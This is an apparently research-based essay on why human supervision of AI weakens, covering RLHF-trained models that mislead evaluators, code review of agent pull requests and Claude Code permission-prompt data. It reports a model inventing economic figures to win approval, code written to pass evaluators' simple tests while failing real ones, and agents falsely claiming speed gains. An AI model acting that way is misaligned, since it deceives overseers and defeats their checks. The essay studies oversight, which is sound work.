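The students spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, with greater variety. Reduced attention therefore probably does not explain the programming result. The timing is less informative for the reading questions, because evaluators used the full three minutes with both versions of the model. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), too long to read properly in that time, so evaluators probably relied heavily on the model's argument.

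The evaluators' comments, and the programs themselves, suggest that the usual warning signs no longer helped them spot wrong answers. Before RLHF, a model arguing for a wrong answer might switch from defending one option to defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. In one case it made up figures for the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

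The students often began by looking for code that would fail on unusual inputs, such as a line that reads beyond the end of a list. After RLHF the model made fewer mistakes of this kind. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, whereas wrong programs from the earlier version typically failed the first. One program that passed all the evaluator's tests passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the earlier version's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of them but failed the evaluator's. The later programs were also harder to read, so the students relied more on testing and less on following the logic.

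This is good evidence that reviewers can look carefully for the wrong signs. But in the programming task, the researchers designed the training around the students' checking habits. A pilot study showed that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. It is not very surprising that the model then got past simple tests. The increase in mistaken judgements among the ten students was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), although nine of them got worse.

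The results on the reading questions partly address this objection. In one version, the ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare the answers of two models, and the detection rate fell by about as much as it did with task-specific ratings.

The experiment still doesn't reproduce a capability jump, because the models became more persuasive without becoming more capable. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often when it was wrong. So training can improve a model without making its errors more convincing. That seems to depend on whether the training rewards correct answers or answers that look correct to someone in a hurry.

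A model's tone can also mislead people. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long-winded. The cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people generally overestimate how accurate language models' answers are, and that adding expressions of uncertainty can help them judge better, according to UC Irvine (2025). This is more a problem of cues than of attention, since someone can read an answer closely and still take its confident tone as a sign that it is true. Expressions of uncertainty would be a useful cue with any model that used them honestly. But if a new model hedged less often while still being wrong, readers who had learned to rely on hedges to spot errors would be worse off than those who had never relied on them.

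### What people expect a machine to find easy

Users also decide where to check before they have seen an answer. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) compared ChatGPT 3.5 with people on 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school assessment. ChatGPT solved 82% of them and the average person 67%, but ChatGPT was no more likely to solve the problems that people found easy. This contradicts the natural assumption that a machine will struggle with whatever people find difficult.

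In one study, 911 people predicted whether ChatGPT would solve a given problem, and another 222 predicted whether a randomly chosen person would. For every additional ten percentage points of people who had failed a problem, the predicted chance of success fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. People evidently recognised only partly that ChatGPT was different. They also lost more confidence in it after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one, and gained more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one.

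Practice did not fully correct the assumption. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions on whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. People were right on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI was right on 66% of both. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for the hard problems. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of participants ended up with this policy and 34% chose the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as an impersonal "black box", the figures were 73% and 15%.

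A jump in capability could strengthen this mistake, because users who see a new model solve a hard problem may conclude that it no longer needs checking on simple work. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. They describe users who see a model add 50-digit numbers, start using it as a calculator, and then see it get 3913 plus 92 wrong.

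Suppose an old model gets 10 of 100 easy questions and 60 of 100 hard ones wrong, and an upgrade cuts the hard errors to 20 but leaves the easy errors at 10. A user who checks only the hard answers, and catches every error there, would catch 67% of all errors instead of 86%, but would still miss the same number, ten. The upgrade would do harm only if it led the user to hand over more easy work, or more important easy work, without checking it.

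Difficulty can still be a good guide. Zhou and colleagues found that it predicted the models' mistakes well on nearly all their tasks, which ranged much more widely than school maths, up to sums with 100 digits. But people may rely on difficulty in the wrong situations. People predicting how ChatGPT would do on the maths problems relied on it too much, while those judging answers for Zhou and colleagues relied on it too little. Perhaps seeing a plausible answer overrides people's doubts about the question.

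The assumption can lead supervisors to check in the wrong place, but it is not really a stale cue, because people bring it from their experience of other people. A newcomer to AI would be as likely to hold it as someone who had used weak models for years, so comparing the two groups would not reveal it. Dreyfuss and Raux also model the assumption's effects as a technology improves. In their model, people adopt the technology later than they should, then use it too widely, including for tasks that humans still do better.

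A field experiment with the same paper's parenting chatbot, Dewey, suggests that people become more cautious after seeing bizarre errors than after seeing understandable ones. The researchers showed 905 current or expectant parents real exchanges in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. Some saw useless answers that were understandable mistakes, comparable to explaining where to install a baby's car seat when the parent had asked which brand to buy. Others saw equally useless but bizarre answers, comparable to recommending a brand of baby food to the same parent. Trust fell 75% further among those who saw the bizarre errors, and 39% of them asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group.

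If stronger models make more understandable mistakes, their users may stay more trusting even when they catch those mistakes. That would encourage users to check less carefully, even without a long run of correct work. However, the parents were deciding whether to use a chatbot and were not supervising its work, so it is uncertain whether reviewers would react the same way.

### Less effort with better advice

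An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua provides more direct evidence on relaxed attention. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge applicants' maths ability from 44 job applications. The data came from an international test of adult skills, so each applicant had a real score that was not obvious from the résumé. Some recruiters received recommendations from an AI that was right about 85% of the time, others from one that was right about 75% of the time, and the rest worked without AI.

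Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* on the results. Mollick writes that recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice, while those with the worse AI stayed more alert and made better decisions. Collins then estimated the recruiters' accuracy from the regression results in Dell'Acqua's working paper.

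| AI advice | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 72.3% |
| Worse AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

On these figures the three groups did about equally well, and recruiters with the better and worse AI differed by one percentage point. The difference was clearer in a score that accounted for how confident recruiters were in each decision. Recruiters with the worse AI scored higher on it, but the difference was barely statistically significant, and only after the analysis included additional controls.

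Collins draws nearly the opposite lesson to Mollick's. Recruiters with the better AI would have scored 85% by accepting all of its answers, and using their own judgement lowered their score by more than ten percentage points. For simple prediction tasks like this, Collins would remove the recruiters instead of trying to keep them attentive.

The figures also make it unlikely that recruiters simply followed the AI. The better AI was right 85% of the time and the recruiters using it 74.4%, a gap of nearly five decisions over 44 applications, so the average recruiter must have overruled it about five times or more. The recruiters may have put in less effort and still intervened too often. More effort might not have helped much, because people who were right 72% of the time without AI had to recognise the minority of cases where a more accurate system was wrong.

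The effort result still matters. Collins is more optimistic that it would hold up in a repeat of the experiment than that the accuracy result would, and it is what relaxed attention would produce. Stale cues probably didn't cause it, because recruiters in both groups read that their AI's mistakes had come on close calls. But the experiment compares two levels of AI quality without moving any recruiter from the worse AI to the better one.

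It is also unclear what made the recruiters relax. Before starting, they read a description of their AI. The better one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the worse one had performed "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that any effect came from this wording rather than from the difference between 85% and 75%, and suggests giving people the better AI with the worse one's description to test this. If they then stayed alert, the way an employer or developer announced a new model could affect how closely people checked it, even before they had seen any of its work.

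## Code review before and after AI agents

In code review, someone reads a change to a program before it becomes part of the shared code. On hosting sites such as GitHub, the author proposes the change in a pull request, and reviewers can comment on it, ask for revisions, merge it into the project or close it without merging.

Coding agents now open large numbers of pull requests. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex agent (a later product than the 2021 model of the same name) opened more than 400,000 on GitHub within two months of its release. Many programmers therefore supervise AI through code review, a routine they learned by reviewing each other's code.

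If reviewers now miss more defects, they may have become less attentive or be relying on outdated cues. Or the code may have become harder to judge, so that equally careful reviewers catch a smaller share of its defects. There may also be more code than anyone has time to read. These explanations need different remedies. For example, a list of new warning signs won't help a reviewer with 40 changes waiting.

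### What reviewers missed in human code

Reviewers missed many defects before AI wrote any of the code. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, three of which the researchers had planted. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that they differed in how readily they flagged code as well as in skill.

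Braz and colleagues tested whether reviewers miss such faults because they can't recognise them or because they aren't looking. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 146 people reviewed code that did not safely handle the data it received, which is a common and well-known fault. Many who missed it at first found it once the researchers told them the code had a vulnerability, but another 60 still could not find it.

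In *Less is More* (2022), a second experiment with 150 people, asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist, even one tailored to the code change and its vulnerabilities, brought no significant further improvement. So giving reviewers a list of current warning signs may do less than one would hope to correct their reliance on outdated ones, at least when they already know what kind of fault to look for.

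Reviewers also disagree about human code that has no planted faults. METR asked four maintainers to judge a mix of AI-written changes and 47 human-written ones that their projects had already merged, without telling them which were which. The maintainers would have merged 68% of the human-written changes.

A low detection rate for AI-written code is therefore weak evidence that AI has damaged code review. The evidence would be much stronger if the same reviewers did better on comparable human-written code, or had done better a few years earlier.

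### Silent defects in code that passes its checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on how people review an agent's code. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a defect that the automated checks missed, and one with a failure that they caught. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

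One task was to total the charges on members' accounts. The faulty version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and nine of the 12 people who received it found and fixed the defect. Another task was to merge overlapping class times. The faulty version also merged classes that ran back to back, because the code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than". Only one person in 12 fixed that defect. Because the results differed so much between tasks, the overall rate depends as much on the choice of defects as on the reviewers.

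Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so asking them how sure they were would have revealed little about whether they had missed a defect.

Reviewers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. This doesn't show that looking longer helps, because the longer time includes fixing the defect. A better clue is that people who caught the defect spent 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, which logs of clicks and keystrokes would record as inactivity.

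Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each person got. The table covers the 43 silent defects that participants failed to resolve.

| How far the participant got | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
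| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Only six cases look like a plain failure to check. The largest group did check, but in ways that could not have exposed the defect. In the account task, rerunning the supplied example could not show whether refunds were handled correctly. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have immediately produced the wrong total. Someone might rerun the example to avoid more work or because they can't think of a better test, and the records don't show which. The five people who produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it resemble the students in the life-support experiment who opened the right readings without taking them in.

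The most likely explanation for these misses is that the defects were hard to find, although low stakes may have contributed. One participant said that the tasks did not seem important enough to deserve more effort. A long run of good work can't explain the misses, because four of the six tasks contained a defect, and neither can the volume of code, because participants reviewed one function at a time.

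The experiment does not show that code written by agents is harder to judge than code written by people, because the researchers planted the defects and nobody reviewed the same code under a human author's name.

More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Frequent users might have done worse than newcomers if stale cues were a large problem, and should have done better if practice with agents taught people to supervise them. But a moderate effect in either direction could easily go undetected in a sample of 36, and the analysis did not separate people who had learned on weak agents from those who had used only strong ones.

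The improvement in the second round may matter more for the question of old habits. Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had actually performed. They then checked about as often as before, going beyond the required checks in 91% of cases, compared with 92% in the first round, but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. People can apparently get much better at directing their checks within one session. Practice and the discovery that the experiment contained traps may explain some of the improvement. Still, it fits the results from Braz and colleagues, in which many reviewers could find a fault once they knew there was one.

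### After a visible failure

One result from the experiment, taken at face value, suggests that participants became less attentive after a single correct task. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. In the life-support experiment, by contrast, an early failure made students check more for the rest of the session.

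The 11 cases came from only six people. Each participant met the three kinds of task in the same order in both rounds, so the comparison is between those six people and a different 12. It can't separate the effect of the correct task from differences in ability between the two groups. The position of the silent defect is another problem, because it always came last in the round for the six, and earlier for some of the others. Only some of the programming tasks appeared in both groups. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for how hard each task was, but they estimated each task's difficulty from only about 12 attempts.

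The 9% is also oddly low. Participants resolved about 40% of silent defects when no visible failure had come earlier in the round, so if the warning had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to roughly 40%. Either a success after a failure makes people more careless than they were before the failure, or much of the gap comes from chance and from who happened to be in the group. The second explanation seems more likely, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, not conclusive.

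### Merged without a revision

Records from real projects cover far more people than any experiment, but they rarely show whether the merged code was correct. *AI code lasts longer than human code, new study finds*, by Lewis, reports that 75% of merged pull requests from agents went through review without revision. Lewis attributes the figure to researchers at Japan's Nara Institute of Science and Technology, who analysed 1,664 merged pull requests in 197 open-source projects. Developers may be approving bugs without reading the code properly because the burden of review is growing, Lewis suggests.

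Other counts are similar. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) manually inspected 364 merged pull requests from agents and found neither a round of feedback nor a reviewer's own edits in 79% of them.

But people's code is often merged without revision too. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that 58.5% of merged pull requests from people contained only the original submission, compared with 54.9% of those from agents.

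A sample of merged pull requests also leaves out those that reviewers closed because of serious defects, which are the clearest successes of review. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests from five agents, whether or not they were merged. Projects merged 71.5%, closed 21.6% without merging, and had not yet decided on the other 6.9%. If three quarters of the merged ones needed no revision, then out of every 100 pull requests, about 54 were merged unchanged, 18 were merged after changes, and 22 were closed without merging. This estimate is rough because it combines two samples, but it looks much less like automatic approval than the 75% figure does.

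*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that unmerged pull requests tended to be larger than merged ones and to fail more automated checks. Reviewers or the checks had evidently filtered out some of the worst work. But projects also close pull requests for changes they no longer want, so not every closed pull request is a caught defect.

How often people give feedback on or edit a pull request varies widely between agents. Among the merged pull requests that researchers inspected by hand, people had done so in 29 of Copilot's 49 and one of Codex's 167. Codex accounted for about two thirds of the 33,596 pull requests, and its median decision time was under an hour. Developers who read and correct an agent's work before opening a pull request have little left to do once it is open. Figures that combine several agents may therefore reflect how people use the most common agent more than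 how carefully they review.

### Approving more, or checking more

If supervisors relax with experience, individual reviewers should become more lenient over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents between January and July 2025. From the first tenth of a person's reviews to the last, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to specific lines of code, fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

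In the same repositories, the approval rate for human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient with everyone. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller, and a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. Yu and colleagues conclude that reflexive habituation under a growing workload fits the pattern better than justified trust alone.

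The paper relies mainly on the fall in comments, which is weaker evidence than it looks. Reviewers who find fewer problems have less to write, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if everyone read just as carefully. Comments fell among reviewers who had become more approving and stayed about the same among those whose approval rate was stable, as would be expected if the code had improved. The developers of the four main agents all updated them during 2025, and reviewers may also have learned to give the agents more suitable work. The paper acknowledges that it has no measure of whether the code got better.

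*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up using the same reviews, weakens the case a little further. Although reviewers approved more often over time, their comments stayed about as specific, contrary to the prediction that comments would become vaguer as reviewers relaxed. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the last, and there was no reliable change in how often comments referred to specific code or requested action.

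The median time between opening a pull request and reviewing it more than tripled, from 3.9 hours in the first half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. This measure doesn't show whether reviewers thought for longer or had longer queues. Longer queues seem more likely, which would suggest that the volume of pull requests caused the delay.

Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite trend, with projects reviewing more of agents' work as the agents improved. In the pull-request histories of 2,860 repositories up to February 2026, the share of agents' merged changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human changes. The median time to merge an agent's change also rose, from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours.

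Both trends can be real, since more changes may now get a review while each review has become lighter. The two studies also cover partly different months. Projects that adopted agents later may have been more careful from the start, in which case the average would change without anyone's habits changing.

The trend in independent review also depends on whether an agent counts as an author or a tool. In the average project, the person who opened a merged pull request was the only human who looked at it in 40.1% of cases for agent pull requests, compared with 21.5% for human ones. If the agent is the author, this person is an independent reviewer, and independent review has become more common. But it has become much rarer if the agent is a tool, because this person is then checking their own work. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible.

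Other evidence does not suggest that familiarity makes reviewers careless. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' changes faster than people's, but that merge times stayed fairly stable from one quarter to the next. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers, who said they were less willing to accept an AI-written revision without further explanation than a human one, even when both had passed the same automated checks. The gap was widest for changes meant to tidy the code without altering what it does, where 146 people rated the AI revision lower and 21 rated it higher. Years of reviewing experience made no detectable difference. But the survey recorded only what people said they would do, and stated trust has been a poor guide to actual checking in the past.

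### Defects that tests leave for the reader

METR's study with the four maintainers covers five models from mid-2024 to late 2025, so it gives some idea of whether the failures that tests catch disappear first as models improve. The maintainers judged 296 AI-written changes to three well-known Python projects. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, and after adjusting for this, METR found that the share of AI changes they would merge was on average 24 percentage points below the share that passed the automated tests.

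Successive Claude models failed in different ways. More of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes passed the tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but the maintainers also found more that passed without properly solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 produced few additional changes that the maintainers would merge, but many of its failures passed the tests and were badly written, whereas more of the earlier failures had not passed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality.

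A supervisor who had learned to treat failed tests as the main sign of trouble would have seen them less and less often. For part of this period, faults that could only be found by reading the code became more common. This is some of the best evidence that a warning sign can become less reliable between real generations of models.

These figures are weaker evidence about whether reviewers notice faults, because they include only the faults that maintainers caught, and nobody knows how many the maintainers missed. It is also unclear whether the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions keeps growing. The gap widened by 9.6 percentage points a year across the five models, but this trend was only weakly significant. The estimate fell to an uncertain 4.1 points a year when METR left out GPT-5, the only one of the five that was not the best available model at its release. Much stronger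 models have appeared since.

Some faults get past both the tests and the reviewer. For example, an agent may claim that a change makes a program faster when it doesn't. The program still works, so the tests pass. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), researchers re-ran 30 merged changes that agents had claimed would improve speed, and nine brought no significant improvement or made the program slower. Whether a project merged a change varied with the agent's record in that project and with how readily the project merged other changes from agents. The researchers found no link between merging and the change's own tests or measurements, and maintainers rarely asked for evidence.

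Maintainers who had relaxed their attention would go by an agent's record instead of the evidence. But most of the rejected claims failed when the researchers re-ran them, so the maintainers had not approved changes blindly. The 30 merged changes were chosen because they were practical to re-run, not at random, and the researchers did not test people's claims in the same way. Programmers have probably always merged some speed improvements on trust.

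Security is harder to assess from such records. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged some changes that a security scanner had flagged, with no visible discussion of security. But scanners raise false alarms, and a reviewer can consider a warning and dismiss it without writing anything down.

Later repairs might show what reviewers missed. Lewis describes a Concordia University study which found that, at any given time, developers were 16% less likely to modify agents' code than human code. When they did modify it, 26.3% of the changes were bug fixes, compared with 23% for human code. Lewis infers that agents' code has more hidden bugs, which go unrepaired for longer, but the figures don't show this. With 84% as many modifications, agents' code would receive about 22 bug fixes for every 23 in the same amount of human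 code. It could still contain more bugs that nobody has found.

The longer survival of agents' code depends on how researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) shows that the results depend heavily on whether researchers include files copied in from other projects, which made up 34.1% of the human lines but under 4% of the agents'. Including them raised one estimate of how often developers modified human code from 30.1% to 50.3%. Developers did not modify agents' code sooner than people's in any of the paper's study designs, but this does not show that reviewers had caught the defects.

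### More code than time

Practitioners mostly blame problems in code review on the volume of code. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to help sort through 3,100 articles and Reddit discussions about code review, then built a theory of what the writers thought was going wrong. In the most common account, agents produce code faster than people can read it, so reviewers skim. Writers also complained that polished code makes reviewers less careful, and that nobody can explain why an agent wrote something as it did. A reviewer who doesn't know what the code was meant to do may miss a fault even when reading carefully. The theory is based on what people say about review and has not yet been tested.

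The last complaint is about how difficult the code is, not how diligent the reviewer is. Spinellis makes a related argument in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*. Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand will probably fail unless they understand it first. Someone can approve an agent's change without understanding it, and can wrongly believe that they do. Spinellis offers no new data, but the confident participants in *Looks Fine to Me* behaved much as one would expect from this argument.

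Agents can also make people read the same code several times. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) said that after asking an agent to fix one problem, they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed other parts. They also found the code harder to judge because they hadn't written it.

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished the questionnaire. The sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI tools for code review and has an interest in showing that human reviewers can't keep up. According to a VentureBeat article (Kerner, 2026), half the respondents said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 67% said that pull requests had grown. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck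 in delivering software, according to 45% of respondents.

If a team has 25% more pull requests and each is 25% longer, it has 56% more code to review. If its review hours stay the same, it has 36% less time for each line. Reviewers could then catch a smaller share of errors without becoming complacent or relying on outdated signs.

Yet 82% of respondents said that developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-written code before merging it. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human ones, while 58% said that they understood the intent but not every detail. In addition, 68% said that reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed closer scrutiny. This could mean that the cues reviewers relied on no longer work, but it could equally mean that they never had good cues. The survey had no question about how well reviewers had judged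 human code before.

*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) reports data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, another company that sells products in this market, and warns of the company's commercial interest. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, median review time rose by 441.5%, merges with no review by 31.3%, and incidents per pull request by 242.7%. Teams with mature engineering practices did no better than the rest. Osmani concludes that reviewers could not keep up with the volume.

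These are relative increases, which are hard to interpret without the starting levels. A 31.3% rise in unreviewed merges could mean going from 10% to about 13%. The rise in incidents could come from worse code, weaker review or both, and teams that adopted AI quickly may have changed other things at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, found that unreviewed merges fell in open-source projects, which may be under less pressure to ship than companies.

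The volume of AI-written code is unlikely to explain poor review in projects that receive very little of it. According to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026), the median repository in one large dataset had only one or two pull requests from agents in three months. A single developer reviewed, corrected and merged the agent's work in 78.9% of cases. One such change every six weeks or so is a light load, though a maintainer may work on several projects. If review is failing in these projects, the cause is more likely to be the difficulty of the code or the reviewer's habits. Volume could still account for most of the defects that get through overall, because the busiest projects and companies produce far more of the AI-written code.

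Few organisations could tell which of these problems they have. In the LeadDev survey, 22% of respondents said their organisations tracked defects that escaped into production, while 30% said theirs tracked how much AI they used.

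## Usage records and incidents

Companies that make coding agents can see much more than most customers can of how people supervise those agents, because the software records every approval and interruption. Some of the most detailed public figures come from Anthropic and cover its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Court decisions about AI errors, by contrast, describe mistakes that one person missed before filing a document and another person caught later.

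### Approving almost everything

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August, the figure had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that many people approve by reflex, which would be a case of relaxed attention.

The approval rate alone can't establish this. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a supervisor who rejects every dangerous command and no others will approve 99.9% of commands. Newer models may also have proposed fewer commands worth refusing. Anthropic does not explain how it calculated either figure.

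The mix of prompts was also changing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. If people exempt the commands they trust, a larger share of the remaining prompts should be for doubtful commands, and refusals should become more common. Refusals instead became rarer, which makes the 97% somewhat more worrying.

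But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they were evidently not approving everything they saw. A plan is easier to read than a shell command and gives people more to disagree with, and someone may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. People also seem to save their attention for the decisions they expect to matter. Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast in their survey, where most people who carefully reviewed an agent's code still approved some of its actions with little scrutiny.

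### One dangerous command each

Anthropic also tested whether people would notice a command they should refuse. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

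143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop is a difference between groups of people. It may show that testers' attention relaxed during a session, but those who had already answered 50 prompts may instead have been the ones who clicked through fastest. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group, or whether it chose the timing at random.

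Even at face value, the drop accounts for few of the 910 misses. If everyone had done as well as the people tested early, about 179 testers would have refused the command instead of 143, a difference of 36. Most testers missed the command even when it came early. They may have already formed a habit of approving prompts in their own work with agents, or they may never have read such prompts closely.

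Anthropic does not give the share of harmless commands that the testers refused, which would help show whether they read the prompts and judged them leniently or hardly read them. If they refused 3%, as ordinary users did, the equal-variance model from signal detection theory gives a d′ of about 0.8. That is very low for clearly dangerous commands, and suggests that many testers did not take in what they were approving.

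The low stakes probably contributed, since the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. A developer at work might do better. Anthropic also had a reason to want a low figure, because it published the test to announce that an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands, would replace most permission prompts by default. In an earlier post on the classifier, Anthropic was more cautious and conceded that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The August test compares the classifier with how people typically approve commands in a study, and does not show how well a careful reviewer would do.

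### More freedom and more interruptions

Users can supervise an agent by approving each command, or by letting it work and stopping it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that as Claude Code users gain experience, they approve all actions automatically in more of their sessions and also interrupt more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

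Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. Another interpretation is that supervision decays as people tire of the prompts and switch them off, but the rise in interruptions is hard to explain if they have stopped paying attention. And if prompts catch only about one dangerous command in seven, as in the August test, users who switch them off may not be losing much protection.

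The evidence that experienced users change their supervision strategy is weaker than the near doubling of interruptions suggests. They still let about 91% of turns run without interrupting, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same data that they grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000, people most often stopped Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but 17% of the time they stopped it because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% of the time because they already had enough help to continue alone.

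Turns are also an awkward unit because they can contain different numbers of actions. Suppose a newcomer's typical turn contains five actions and an experienced user's contains 20. If the newcomer interrupts 5% of turns and the experienced user interrupts 9%, the newcomer would interrupt once per 100 actions and the experienced user less than once per 200. The experienced user would therefore interrupt less often per action, despite interrupting a larger share of turns. Anthropic does not report interruptions per action.

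It mentions two other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings push everyone towards approving each action at first. Selection could also matter, because heavy users may have supervised differently from the start. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and it was published five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

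More detailed records could help distinguish decay from a change of strategy:

| What to measure | If supervision has decayed | If the strategy has changed |
|---|---|---|
| When people interrupt | At random, or after the damage | Mostly when work is going wrong, before the damage |
| Known errors planted in automatically approved sessions | Experienced users catch fewer than newcomers who approve each step | They catch at least as many |
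| Harm on tasks of equal difficulty | Rises as a user gains experience | Stays level or falls |
| What people do while the agent works | Leave it running unread | Read its output and check results |

Both could also be true of the same person. Someone might stop reading permission prompts, notice this, and start watching the agent's results more carefully. Following the same users over time would show the order of these changes.

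Anthropic's records of its own staff follow one organisation as the models and the product improved, though the people recorded may not be the same throughout. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The natural explanation is that the agent needed less help, but the fall could also partly mean that people were catching fewer defects. The higher success rate doesn't rule this out, because Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded and could have counted work with a silent defect as a success.

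Among customers using Anthropic's models through its API, humans appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. The lower figure need not be a sign of complacency, because checking each step is less practical when there are hundreds of them. But as people hand over more complex work, a habit of approving every step will cover less of it.

### Gradual growth between model releases

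If people relaxed their supervision because a stronger model had arrived, their behavior should change abruptly at each release. Anthropic found that the length of Claude Code turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, and the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds.

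Anthropic concludes that greater capability is not the only cause, and that heavy users may have been building trust in the agent while giving it more ambitious tasks. This fits relaxed attention better than stale cues as an explanation, because attention can relax even if the model never changes. It also suggests that changes in how people supervise may not coincide with the arrival of a new model.

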